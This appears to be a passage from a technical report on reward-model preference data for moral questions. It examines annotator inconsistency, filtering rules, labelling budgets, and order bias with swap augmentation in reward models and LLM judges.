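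Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the language model were all identical. They judged that 25 showed non-attitudes, where the person had no real view to report. Fourteen showed preferences that people had constructed on the spot, four showed confusion about the task, and one showed a real but unsettled view. In one case of confusion, the chatbot had only repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored that response 47 one time and 1 the other.

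The classification depended heavily on the subject. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes. Of the four cases involving contested values, three counted as constructed preferences and one as an unsettled view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes but interpreting constructed preferences with caution. Their recommendation implies that inconsistency about contested values is a weaker reason to delete a judgment than inconsistency about a greeting, although four cases are very little evidence.

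PluriHarms doesn't repeat identical prompts, so it compared scores on three pairs of differently worded prompts that it considered equivalent. Across 281 comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

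The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording may have shifted scores mostly in one direction. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Those differences could be chance or wording effects in opposite directions, and the study can't distinguish between these because it didn't repeat any prompt unchanged. The paired prompts also may not be equivalent. One software prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.

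Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio, to study the effect of filtering. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means a person scores prompts on the same theme similarly.

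People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than people with ratios above it. A person's ratio and average score correlated at −0.65. Because the inconsistent raters were systematically more permissive, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise.

People who score everything near the maximum are not automatically consistent on this measure. Someone whose scores vary randomly between 90 and 100 would have a ratio near 1, because the baseline comes from the same narrow range. But the limit of the scale can lower the ratio. Suppose a lenient rater gives five harmful prompts on one theme scores of 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. A stricter rater sees the same differences but would score each prompt 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the stricter rater's scores are 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the variance is 34 instead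 of 200. The stricter rater's baseline shrinks too, but by less if many milder prompts remain below the limit. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from the scale.

The ratio also counts reasonable distinctions as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves argue that a question about self-injury should receive a lower score if the user says they want to avoid the risks. Someone who follows that principle gives more varied scores within the self-injury theme, which raises their ratio. The ratio measures how well the theme predicts a person's scores, not whether they would give the same score again. Scores for repeated prompts would better test the link between consistency and strictness.

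The study's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

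It isn't clear how these counts give 18.6%. The figure could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts together, 28, out of about 150. If it combines both halves, removing the inconsistent annotators changes only 17 of about 150 labels, or 11%. The study also has no randomly chosen half as a control. Some prompts near the threshold would probably change label with any smaller pool, so the study doesn't show how many changes are due to consistency.

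Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. Their results give a reason to doubt filtering by annotator. The inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance of 0.036 in their statistical model) than between annotators (0.008). The annotators also did not fall into a reliable group and an unreliable one, so any cutoff between annotators is somewhat arbitrary.

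### Dropping pairs on which people disagree

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much a disagreement filter can improve a dataset's reported reliability. Wang and colleagues gave annotators six options, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), and no tie option. For each task, they kept only the three most similar judgments. They discarded the 10% of tasks in which even those three were more than two points apart, to avoid training on preferences they couldn't estimate confidently. They also excluded the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero.

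They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They used a version that penalizes large differences more than small ones. κ was 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after they selected similar judgments and removed widely spread ones, and 0.878 after they also removed the averages of zero.

Most of this rise comes from the procedure, because removing tasks on which annotators disagree raises measured agreement. The same steps would produce high agreement even from random answers. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six options at random for every task, so that κ is about 0. Only 28% of tasks would have all three answers within two points of each other, but κ for those tasks would be 0.83. After the team removed tasks whose average rounded to zero, 25% of the original tasks would remain and κ would be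 0.86.

The Nvidia judgments were clearly not random, since about 70% of the tasks were kept and the raw κ was well above zero. Those two figures are better evidence of quality than the final κ of 0.878, which is barely higher than random answers would produce after the same treatment. A dataset that reports only the agreement among its kept labels gives an auditor almost no information about how much people agreed.

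### Keeping only strong preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filters judgments by how strong participants said their preferences were. In its three-day retest, participants preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better (34 of 46), but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The team therefore trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 strong preferences among the 821 judgments, excluding 382 slight preferences and 148 ties.

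The evidence for this cutoff is weak. With only 75 repeats from ten people, a gap of 15 points could easily arise by chance. The scale also allowed ties, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice. If people had no preference and declared ties 18% of the time, as participants did overall, they would pick the same side again about 41% of the time. Participants repeated slight preferences 58.6% of the time, which suggests that these preferences contain some information.

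The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. This doesn't show how well it would do on the slight preferences and ties, which made up almost two-thirds of the judgments. In a moral dataset, the excluded judgments would include many judgments about the dilemmas people find hardest. A team that trains only on strong preferences should still test the reward model on slight ones and report the two results separately.

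Stated strength also depends on how people use the scale. One annotator may choose "much better" for any clear preference, while another reserves it for dangerous advice. The filter would keep far more judgments from the first annotator, even if their preferences are equally strong.

### Alternatives to deletion

The team can record a conflict as a label of 0.5, halfway between a vote for A and a vote for B, instead of discarding it. The training penalty is the one already given for averaged wordings, with q = 0.5, and it is lowest when both responses have the same score. This penalty equals the average of the penalties for one vote for A and one for B, so a 0.5 label has the same effect as keeping both conflicting judgments. The table compares this label with other treatments for one annotator's two answers, with d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4.

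| Treatment of conflicting answers | Share for A in the training data | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Give them half weight | 65.6% | 0.65 |
| Keep both, or record 0.5 | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| Keep both and estimate δ | 61.8% | 0.50 |

Keeping the conflicting judgments gives an estimate close to the true gap of 0.5 without any correction. It also keeps close comparisons in the dataset, from which the reward model learns that neither response is much better. The small remaining error comes from averaging over the two orders, and the regression that estimates δ removes it.

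A 0.5 label derived from conflicting answers differs from a tie that an annotator chooses, because the annotator may have had a definite view each time, or may have had no view and clicked whichever option came first. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option so that people don't have to invent an answer. Wang and colleagues left out ties to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look for small differences. For moral questions, an "unsure" option is worth including in the pilot, because order and wording are more likely to determine the choice when someone has to pick between responses they find equally good.

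Down-weighting inconsistent judgments is a middle option between keeping and discarding them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training penalty by a reliability score, or giving less weight to items that are sensitive to wording. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but it still gives more weight to people with firm views and to questions with easy answers.

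A team can also weight judgments by the stated strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual penalty by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. This raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the result rose from 92.7 to 93.7. A different method, which required larger score gaps for stronger preferences, gave 91.5 and 93.0 in the same two settings. These results suggest that slight preferences can stay in the dataset at a lower weight, but they come from a general benchmark, not from contested moral questions.

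Modeling the offsets makes the fullest use of the data, because conflicting answers help to estimate both d and δ. Ghafouri and colleagues object that even a richer statistical model would put different kinds of response on a single scale of noise. For example, someone with no view about a dilemma and someone torn between two strong duties could both have d close to zero. The objection matters if the team wants to know what people value. But for a reward model that gives each response a single score, both cases support the same small gap between scores. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about what the scores mean than against modeling the offsets.

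Deleting someone's judgments is easier to justify when there is independent evidence that they didn't do the task, such as clicking the left response on nearly every pair or giving a high score to a chatbot reply that merely repeats the question. Changing one's mind about whether to report a friend is not that kind of evidence.

### Whose views a filter removes

Disagreement often has identifiable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes found in 100 randomly chosen disputed examples from each of two preference datasets. People disagreed about how long a response should be, how it should be organized and whether it suited their taste. They also disagreed about refusals, both when a chatbot declined for safety reasons and when choosing between two ways of refusing. A filter that removes disputed pairs would therefore remove evidence about when a chatbot should refuse, which is often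 a moral question.

*PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the harm ratings, reports that judgments depended on the rater as well as the prompt. Models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' scores better than models built around consensus. All the raters were in the United States and the prompts were in English, so the dataset probably understates how much judgments vary across cultures.

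A disagreement filter can hide a stable minority even when it keeps the pair. Suppose 80% of annotators firmly choose 2 and 20% firmly choose −2, and five people judge each pair. If the team keeps the three most similar judgments, as Wang and colleagues did, those three are always identical, so the remaining data show no disagreement. The majority's view becomes the label 94% of the time, and a reward model trained on those labels would estimate the majority's share as 94% instead of 80%.

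Rules based on strength can remove the majority view instead. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer talking to the friend and 40% strongly prefer reporting her, keeping only strong preferences leaves only labels for reporting. Giving slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3 would give reporting 67% of the total weight. There is an argument for counting strong views more, but that is a moral position about how to combine people's preferences, and the team should adopt it openly rather than through a quality rule.

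Consistency filters can also shift the balance of opinion. If a team used the inconsistency ratio to filter PluriHarms, the remaining annotators would be stricter on average. Their demographics would probably not reveal this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, religion and other characteristics explained little of the variation in the ratio. The team would need to compare the judgments themselves, for example by calculating how often kept and discarded answers favor reporting, though even a large difference wouldn't show which group was right.

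Annotators who are each consistent may still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency filter, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. The team can find such cases by asking annotators to explain their choices, then clarify the instructions and collect those labels again.

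Before removing disagreement, the team should check whether each person's own answers are stable. If people on each side give the same answer after a delay, in both orders and under several wordings, the disagreement is probably real and belongs in the dataset. If most people change their answers, it may reflect weak preferences. In either case, the team should keep any excluded judgments in the original records, with the rule used to exclude each one, so that an auditor can restore them and see how the result changes.

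## Dividing a fixed labelling budget

A team pays for every judgment it collects, including those a filter later removes. Repeats, second orders and extra wordings also use judgments that could have gone to new pairs. An example with a fixed budget of 12,000 judgments shows how much of the budget each choice uses.

### Four ways to spend 12,000 judgments

In the table, the order filter assumes d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. The wording filter assumes d = 0.3 and the strict, lenient and plain versions of the plagiarism question. The survival rates come from the filtering formulas in the previous section.

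| Design | What the budget covers | What remains | Judgments per remaining pair or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each pair once, in a random order and wording | 12,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 1 |
| Do the same, but repeat one pair in ten | 10,900 pairs and 1,100 repeats | 10,900 pairs | 1.1 |
| Judge each pair in both orders and keep it if the answers agree | 6,000 pairs | 3,060 pairs | 3.9 |
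| Judge each scenario in three wordings and keep it if all the answers agree | 4,000 scenarios | 1,070 scenarios | 11.2 |

Judging each pair once covers the most pairs, but it can't show whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. Repeating one pair in ten provides that information and reduces the number of pairs by only 9%. Watts and colleagues used this design with three annotators per comparison, and about 5,900 of their roughly 65,000 pairwise judgments were repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small repeated subsets like this in response to the objection that consistency checks cost too much, but they leave open how small a subset can be and still improve the data.

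If half of the 1,100 repeats swap the responses and half leave them in place, each flip rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal very unstable annotators, but not to detect the 3.5-point gap that δ = 0.4 produces. If annotators share an order effect, the team can still detect it from the share of all 12,000 judgments that favour the response in the first slot.

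The order filter first cuts 12,000 pairs to 6,000 by labelling each pair in both orders, then roughly halves that number by discarding pairs whose two answers conflict. A team that keeps the conflicting pairs avoids the second loss.

The figures of 3.9 and 11.2 are not directly comparable, because the wording example assumes a weaker preference. The next table uses the same preference strength for both filters and leaves the offsets unchanged.

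| Preference strength d | Judgments per pair kept by the order filter | Judgments per scenario kept by the wording filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Both filters require the most judgments when the choice is close. Getting a scenario through the wording filter takes almost three times as many judgments when people are evenly torn as when d = 2. A large order effect also increases the number of judgments needed. With d = 0 and δ = 1.5, the order filter requires 6.7 judgments for each pair that passes.

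The price per kept pair overstates how much statistical information is lost, because each surviving pair records two answers that agree and so carries more information than a single label. If every pair had d = 0.5 and the team corrected for the doubled log-odds, the 3,060 surviving pairs would estimate d about as precisely as 10,700 unfiltered judgments. By the same calculation, the 1,070 scenarios that pass the wording filter would give about as much precision as 7,400 unfiltered judgments. But a reward model has to learn about many different situations, and 3,060 pairs cover fewer of them than 12,000 do.

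*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, 12,000 judgments cost $1,200 to $8,400. Each pair that survives the order filter costs about $0.40 to $2.70, and each scenario that survives the wording filter costs about $1.10 to $7.90. Some of the annotators were co-authors who worked without pay, and difficult moral questions may take longer than ordinary ones.

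### One label each or several

Research on whether to buy several labels per item or one label each for more items predates RLHF. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied items with a correct answer and annotators who sometimes get it wrong. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, going from three annotators to eleven adds little accuracy. They tested the trade-off by adding simulated errors to 12 datasets and concluded that extra labels can be worth buying even when new items are free. They also found that choosing which items to relabel is generally better than relabelling everything.

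*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) is more favorable to single labels. Its algorithm trains a model on the raw labels and treats the model's predictions as provisional answers. It then estimates each worker's reliability from how often they disagree with those predictions, and retrains the model using these estimates. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In the experiments, single labels also did best at much lower accuracy, including on real annotations of objects in photographs with a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations.

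The advantage of single labels depended on the algorithm. In one experiment, about a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest answered at random. The new algorithm did best with one label per image, but a standard method of combining labels improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

These results only partly carry over to moral preferences. If the "correct" answer is the response that most people prefer, an accuracy of 82.5% corresponds to d = 1.55, while d = 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of only 62%. Khetan and colleagues also assume that a worker's error rate is the same for every item with the same correct answer, which is false if some dilemmas are harder than others. Their algorithm could also mistake an annotator with a stable minority view for an unreliable one, because both disagree with the model's predictions.

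Preference datasets commonly use one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four labels for each comparison in the MultiPref dataset to simulate typical RLHF data collection. It kept or dropped each annotator's comparisons as a group, because sampling comparisons individually could have left some annotators with only one or two. A team that plans to model differences between annotators needs enough labels from each of them, even if every pair gets just one.

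*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few votes on an item predict the rest of a panel's votes. On three datasets, a second additional vote reduced the prediction error by only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. At all 15 budget settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across all the items worked better than concentrating it on some of them, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

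However, more pairs do not guarantee a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. Its curation did not test consistency across orders or wordings, so the result does not show that filtering for such consistency is worth the budget it uses.

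### Evaluation sets need more labels per item

Teams use an evaluation set, unlike training data, to decide which of two models better matches people's judgments. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five datasets with several labels per item. They created one model that matched the simulated annotators perfectly and another with added errors, then looked for the smallest labelling budget needed to tell the two apart reliably.

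The best design depended on how they scored the models. For accuracy against the majority vote on toxic comments, it used 2,500 judgments with one label per comment. A score that compared the full distribution of answers, so that a 55–45 split counted differently from a 95–5 split, needed only 1,000 judgments, but with 120 labels per comment. Based on these results, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters, often more than ten per item, to measure the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible on a fixed budget.

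These simulations of model comparisons are little help in deciding how many topics a test should cover. At 120 labels per comment, a budget of 1,000 judgments covers only about eight comments. Eight moral scenarios might be enough to distinguish two models in a simulation, but they can't represent loyalty, honesty, harm and the many other subjects on which a chatbot gives advice.

In a later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the same group (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that the required budget is larger when the simulation accounts for people carrying their habits from one item to the next. In the toxicity data, the same annotators had labeled batches of 20 comments. Comparing two models on accuracy required 500 judgments when the simulation drew annotators separately for each comment, but 2,500 when it drew the same annotators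 for a whole batch. Across the eight scoring methods, the budget rose by a factor of two to five. For one score based on the distribution of answers, the best number of annotators per comment rose from 9 to 20.

### When errors are systematic

Extra labels help if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Sheng and colleagues show that below 50% accuracy, additional labels make the majority vote worse. A wording effect can push accuracy on a close moral question below 50% even if every annotator is careful.

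In the earlier example, with d = −0.2 and a wording offset of 0.5 toward reporting, people slightly prefer talking to the friend, but only 43% of annotators choose it. A majority vote of three favors it 39% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven favors it 31% of the time. The extra labels make the majority label more likely to be wrong, even though the dataset looks more certain.

A team that buys a second label for a pair should collect it in the other order, under another wording or from another person. Six labels, one for each combination of two orders and three wordings, cancel the order offset almost completely and average the three wording offsets. Six labels collected under the same conditions leave both the order offset and the wording offset in place.

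Spreading the budget across many prompts can also reduce the effect of wording. If 12,000 prompts come from different users, they describe situations in thousands of different ways, and offsets that favor opposite responses largely cancel across similar prompts. The offsets don't cancel if users share a motive that shapes their wording. People who want permission to report a friend may all describe the friend's behavior harshly, and a larger sample of their questions would still have that bias.

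### Costs beyond the judgments

Writing and checking wordings can take longer than labelling. With three wordings for each of 4,000 scenarios, the team has to write 8,000 new texts, even if the originals already exist. If each takes ten minutes to write and check, the team needs about 1,300 hours. At two minutes per judgment, all 12,000 judgments take 400 hours. The single-judgment design with random wordings also needs several versions of each prompt, so it avoids this work only if the team uses prompts as users wrote them.

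Sheng and colleagues account for such costs by pricing each item separately from its labels. If a scenario costs as much to prepare as five judgments, a budget worth 12,000 judgments pays for 2,000 scenarios with one label each or 1,500 scenarios with three labels each. Tripling the labels per scenario reduces the number of scenarios by only a quarter. The case for collecting several labels per scenario gets stronger as scenarios become more expensive.

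Repeat sessions use more of the labelling budget because some annotators don't return. Suppose the team collects the second order several days later and a fifth of the annotators drop out. The 12,000 judgments then complete both orders for about 5,330 pairs, of which about 2,720 survive the filter, and the number of judgments per surviving pair rises from 3.9 to 4.4. Collecting both judgments in one session avoids the dropouts. If annotators then repeat a remembered answer on half of the pairs, the number falls to 2.6, but only because the filter removes fewer of the judgments it is supposed to catch.

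The effect of fatigue is harder to estimate. Repeated pairs lengthen a session without adding variety, and tired annotators may answer more randomly or rely more on position. Shorter sessions reduce the risk, but the team then has to recruit and train more people. To check for fatigue, the team can compare flip rates early and late in a session, if it placed the repeats at random points in the session. The pace of work matters too. The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* completed 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week as a group, a rate at which 12,000 judgments would take four to six weeks.

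Computing costs depend on the type of reward model. A joint reward model has to process each pair twice to compare the responses in both orders. For four responses to one prompt, a scalar reward model makes four passes, while a joint model that compares every pair in both orders makes twelve. The team pays for these extra passes for as long as it uses the model, whereas it pays for the human judgments only once.

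### Choosing a design

For a general dataset with plentiful prompts, the best default is to collect one judgment per pair in a random order and repeat about one pair in ten. The labels should come from many annotators, with enough from each to estimate that annotator's order effect. A filter that requires nearly four judgments per pair is hard to justify here, since the team can correct for a shared order offset without discarding any data.

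A small moral dataset needs more judgments per scenario, because each scenario is expensive to write and the reward model trains on few similar ones. The same 12,000 judgments could cover 200 scenarios, each in three wordings and two orders, with ten annotators for every combination. With 60 judgments per scenario, chance typically moves a scenario's average share by about 6 percentage points. Writing two new versions of each scenario takes about 67 hours at the earlier rate. The team should keep the conflicting answers and train on the average share instead of filtering them out.

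For an evaluation set, the team should first choose how to score models. If the score counts agreement with the majority, most of the budget should go to more scenarios, with a few labels on each. If it measures how closely a model matches the split in people's views, each scenario needs more than ten annotators. A reasonable starting point for contested moral questions is 100 scenarios with 24 labels each, four for every combination of three wordings and two orders. That takes 2,400 labels, more than the 1,000 suggested by the simulations that ignored annotators' habits. The team can use the later simulation method on its own labels to check whether 2,400 is enough.

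## Training the reward model on both response orders

Swap augmentation adds a copy of each response pair, in reverse order, to the reward model's training data. This can help a joint reward model, which reads both responses in one input and can learn to favor a position. It adds no new information for a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. With either type of model, the copies don't correct a label that an annotator gave because of an order effect.

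### Why the copies do nothing for a scalar model

A scalar reward model's training loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), has no term for position. Suppose a row lists A first and B second, with the first response marked as the winner. The swapped copy lists B first and A second, with the second response marked as the winner. A is still the chosen response and both scores are unchanged, so the loss is the same. Adding the swapped copies therefore has the same effect as showing the model every original row twice.

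The copies do harm if the team estimates the order offset δ as part of the training penalty. If a copy also reverses the recorded display order, δ enters its penalty with the opposite sign, and the sum of the original's and the copy's penalties is lowest at δ = 0, no matter how strongly order affected the annotators. Adding the copy assumes that the annotator would have made the same choice in the other order, which nobody observed. The team should therefore estimate δ from the original records alone.

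Scalar models also performed better in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues trained both types from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset. The best scalar model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, while the joint models scored between 86.1 and 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect the joint task is harder because the model has to judge both responses and then compare them. Most of their joint models also wrote reasons, which can take hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) per comparison. Producing a scalar score takes about as much computing as generating one token.

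An advantage of a joint model that writes reasons is that people can read them. The comparison also used fewer than 7,000 general training pairs, and Wang and colleagues caution that different data could change the conclusions about written reasons. For a dataset of moral preferences, a scalar model is still the simpler default, since the team doesn't have to train it to ignore order.

### How a joint model learns position

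A joint model can use anything in its input that predicts the label, including position. Position predicts the label perfectly if the training file always lists the preferred response first, and less strongly if the imbalance is smaller.

Let s(A,B) be the log-odds the model assigns to the first response when A comes first. If the model ignores order, s(B,A) equals −s(A,B). The table shows what a joint model would learn from many labels on one pair, with d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. "Original order" means the file lists the responses as the annotators saw them.

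| What annotators saw | Training file | Log-odds for A when listed first | Log-odds for A when listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order equally often | Original order | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Each order equally often | Swapped copies added | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A always first | Original order | 0.90 | No data |
| A always first | Swapped copies added | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With balanced orders and no copies, the model reproduces the annotators' order effect. It gives A odds of about 2.5 to 1 when A comes first and almost even odds when A comes second. Adding the copies removes this difference and leaves log-odds of 0.48, the same gap a scalar model learns from balanced labels.

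If annotators always saw A first, adding the swapped copies makes the model consistent but wrong. It favors A by 0.90 in both orders, although the true preference strength is 0.5, because the copies make the annotators' bias toward the first response look like a preference for A.

The same thing happens with a single label. Suppose an annotator picks B only because it came first. The first response wins in the original row and the second wins in the swapped copy, so position no longer predicts the winner, but both rows still favor B. In the earlier example with d = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, 73% of annotators who saw A second chose B, and swap augmentation doubles the number of rows recording those choices. Only labels from annotators who saw A first can offset them, so the team still has to balance the orders annotators see.

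### Making the copies

For a joint model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the pairs into training and test sets before copying anything. Otherwise, the model may train on a pair whose copy is in the test set.
2. Duplicate each training row.
3. Exchange the two responses in the duplicate.
4. Change the label to match. "First" becomes "second", and a rating of −2 on the scale used by Wang and colleagues becomes 2. If the label is the share of annotators who chose the first response, 0.6 becomes 0.4. A tie stays a tie.
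5. If the row includes written reasons, exchange the references to each response.
6. Mark the row as a copy and link it to the original judgment, without changing the record of what the annotator saw.

Written reasons need the most care when the order is swapped, because they often refer to the responses by position. A script that changes every "Response 1" to "Response 2" and then every "Response 2" to "Response 1" will leave only "Response 1" in the text. The script has to swap both labels at once, and even then it may miss phrases such as "the former" or "the next answer".

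The copies contain no new judgments, so expanding 10,000 labels into 20,000 rows doesn't make the estimate of people's preferences more precise. Each copy keeps the original choice, so a flip rate calculated from the copies would be zero even if annotators would have chosen differently with the responses in the other order.

Listing each pair once, in a random order, takes less compute than including both orders, but it breaks the link between position and label only on average rather than for every pair. If the team plans to train on the data twice anyway, it can reverse every pair for the second pass, so the model sees both orders with no extra compute.

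Training on a balanced file doesn't guarantee a consistent model. Most experiments with joint models use judges, which are language models that read two responses and write which one is better. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on explanations written by a larger model, with the better response in each position equally often. They tested it on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with one objectively correct response each. The share of pairs on which the judge chose the same response in both orders fell from 68.9% before training to 62.9% after it. On a larger test set of their own, it fell from 68.6% to 57.1%. They suspect that imitating another model's explanations caused the decline in performance.

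### Early tests of swap augmentation

Swap augmentation helped in the early experiments, but not always in the same way. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 comparisons that GPT-4 had labeled. They tested it on 5,000 more comparisons, each in both orders.

| | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 73.45% | 78.89% |
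| Verdict changed in favor of the first slot | 19.83% | 15.34% |
| Verdict changed in favor of the second slot | 6.72% | 5.77% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 76.51% |

Adding the swapped copies raised consistency by 5.44 percentage points but agreement with GPT-4 by less than one. Training on 10,000 comparisons instead of 3,500, without copies, helped more, giving a consistency of 78.25% and an agreement of 78.89%. The copies require no new labeling, but the model learns from them only that position is irrelevant, while from new labels it also learns which responses are better.

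The same study suggests that a joint model's preference for a position doesn't come only from its labels. When GPT-4's verdicts changed with order, they favored the second slot slightly more often than the first (8.10% against 6.10% of pairs). The largest JudgeLM model, which learned from GPT-4's labels, favored the first slot more often than the second (5.55% against 3.09%). A model trained on perfectly balanced human labels might therefore still favor one slot.

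An unfamiliar input format can also make a model rely more on position. When Zhu and colleagues trained a judge without reference answers and then tested it with reference answers, its consistency was only 67.75%, and 29.44% of its verdicts changed in favor of the first slot. A team that adds a policy document or a set of moral principles to the judge's input after training should measure the order effect again.

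*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 268,000 examples from existing preference datasets and about 8,500 pairs designed to mislead it. In those pairs, the worse response contained a serious error but had a style that judges tend to favor.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without and with copies | Same choice in both orders, without and with copies |
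|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 76.4% and 81.4% | 88.5% and 91.9% |
| HHH | 88.5% and 88.7% | 93.2% and 90.0% |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% and 80.5% | 88.3% and 88.4% |

The copies improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but Park and colleagues report no significant improvement in consistency. Consistency fell by 3.2 points on HHH, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and is the closest of the three to moral advice. HHH has only 221 pairs, so this drop amounts to about seven pairs.

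The misleading pairs did more for consistency than the swapped copies. Adding them to training that already included the copies raised average consistency across the three benchmarks from 79.5% to 89.0%. In the working model, a judge that always gives its more likely answer changes its verdict with order only when the order offset is larger than the preference strength. Training can therefore make a judge more consistent by reducing its order offset or by helping it distinguish the responses more clearly. The misleading pairs probably worked in the second way, which helps less on a moral question where people's preference is weak.

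Judges, like annotators, look more consistent on easy questions. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found them least consistent on the hardest one.

The most relevant early result for human labels comes from HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues trained a joint model to write the annotators' reasons and then name the better response. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when its training data included copies with the two responses swapped, and 86.8 without those copies.

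| RewardBench category | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 76.1 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.0 | 84.9 |

Almost all of the improvement came from Chat-Hard, which compares good responses with better ones, and two of the four scores fell. Wang and colleagues say the copies probably helped by reducing position bias. The pattern fits this explanation, since order matters most when responses are close in quality, but these accuracy scores don't measure whether the model became more consistent across orders.

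### Rewarding a model in both orders at once

Ordinary swap augmentation penalizes errors on a pair and its swapped copy separately, so the model incurs no additional penalty for doing well on one and badly on the other. Recent methods link the two orders through reinforcement learning. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

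In Xu and colleagues' EIS-GRPO method, the judge writes 32 verdicts on each pair of responses, 16 in each order. A verdict receives a reward if it names the correct response. Training compares that reward with the average for the same order and with the average across both orders, then adds the two comparisons.

Suppose the judge is right in 14 of 16 verdicts when the better response comes first, but in only 6 of 16 when it comes second. After the method scales the differences by how much the rewards vary, a correct verdict gets a weight of about 1.2 in the first case and about 2.1 in the second, so the judge learns more from correct verdicts in the order where it is less accurate.

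Xu and colleagues trained the same starting model in several ways on about 10,000 pairs of reasoning answers. The table gives results on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. "Correct" means that the judge chose the right response in both orders, and "consistent" means that it chose the same response in both orders, whether right or wrong.

| Training | JudgeBench: correct | JudgeBench: consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench: correct | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistent |
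|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| One order per pair, balanced overall | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Swapped copies, same training time | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Swapped copies, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
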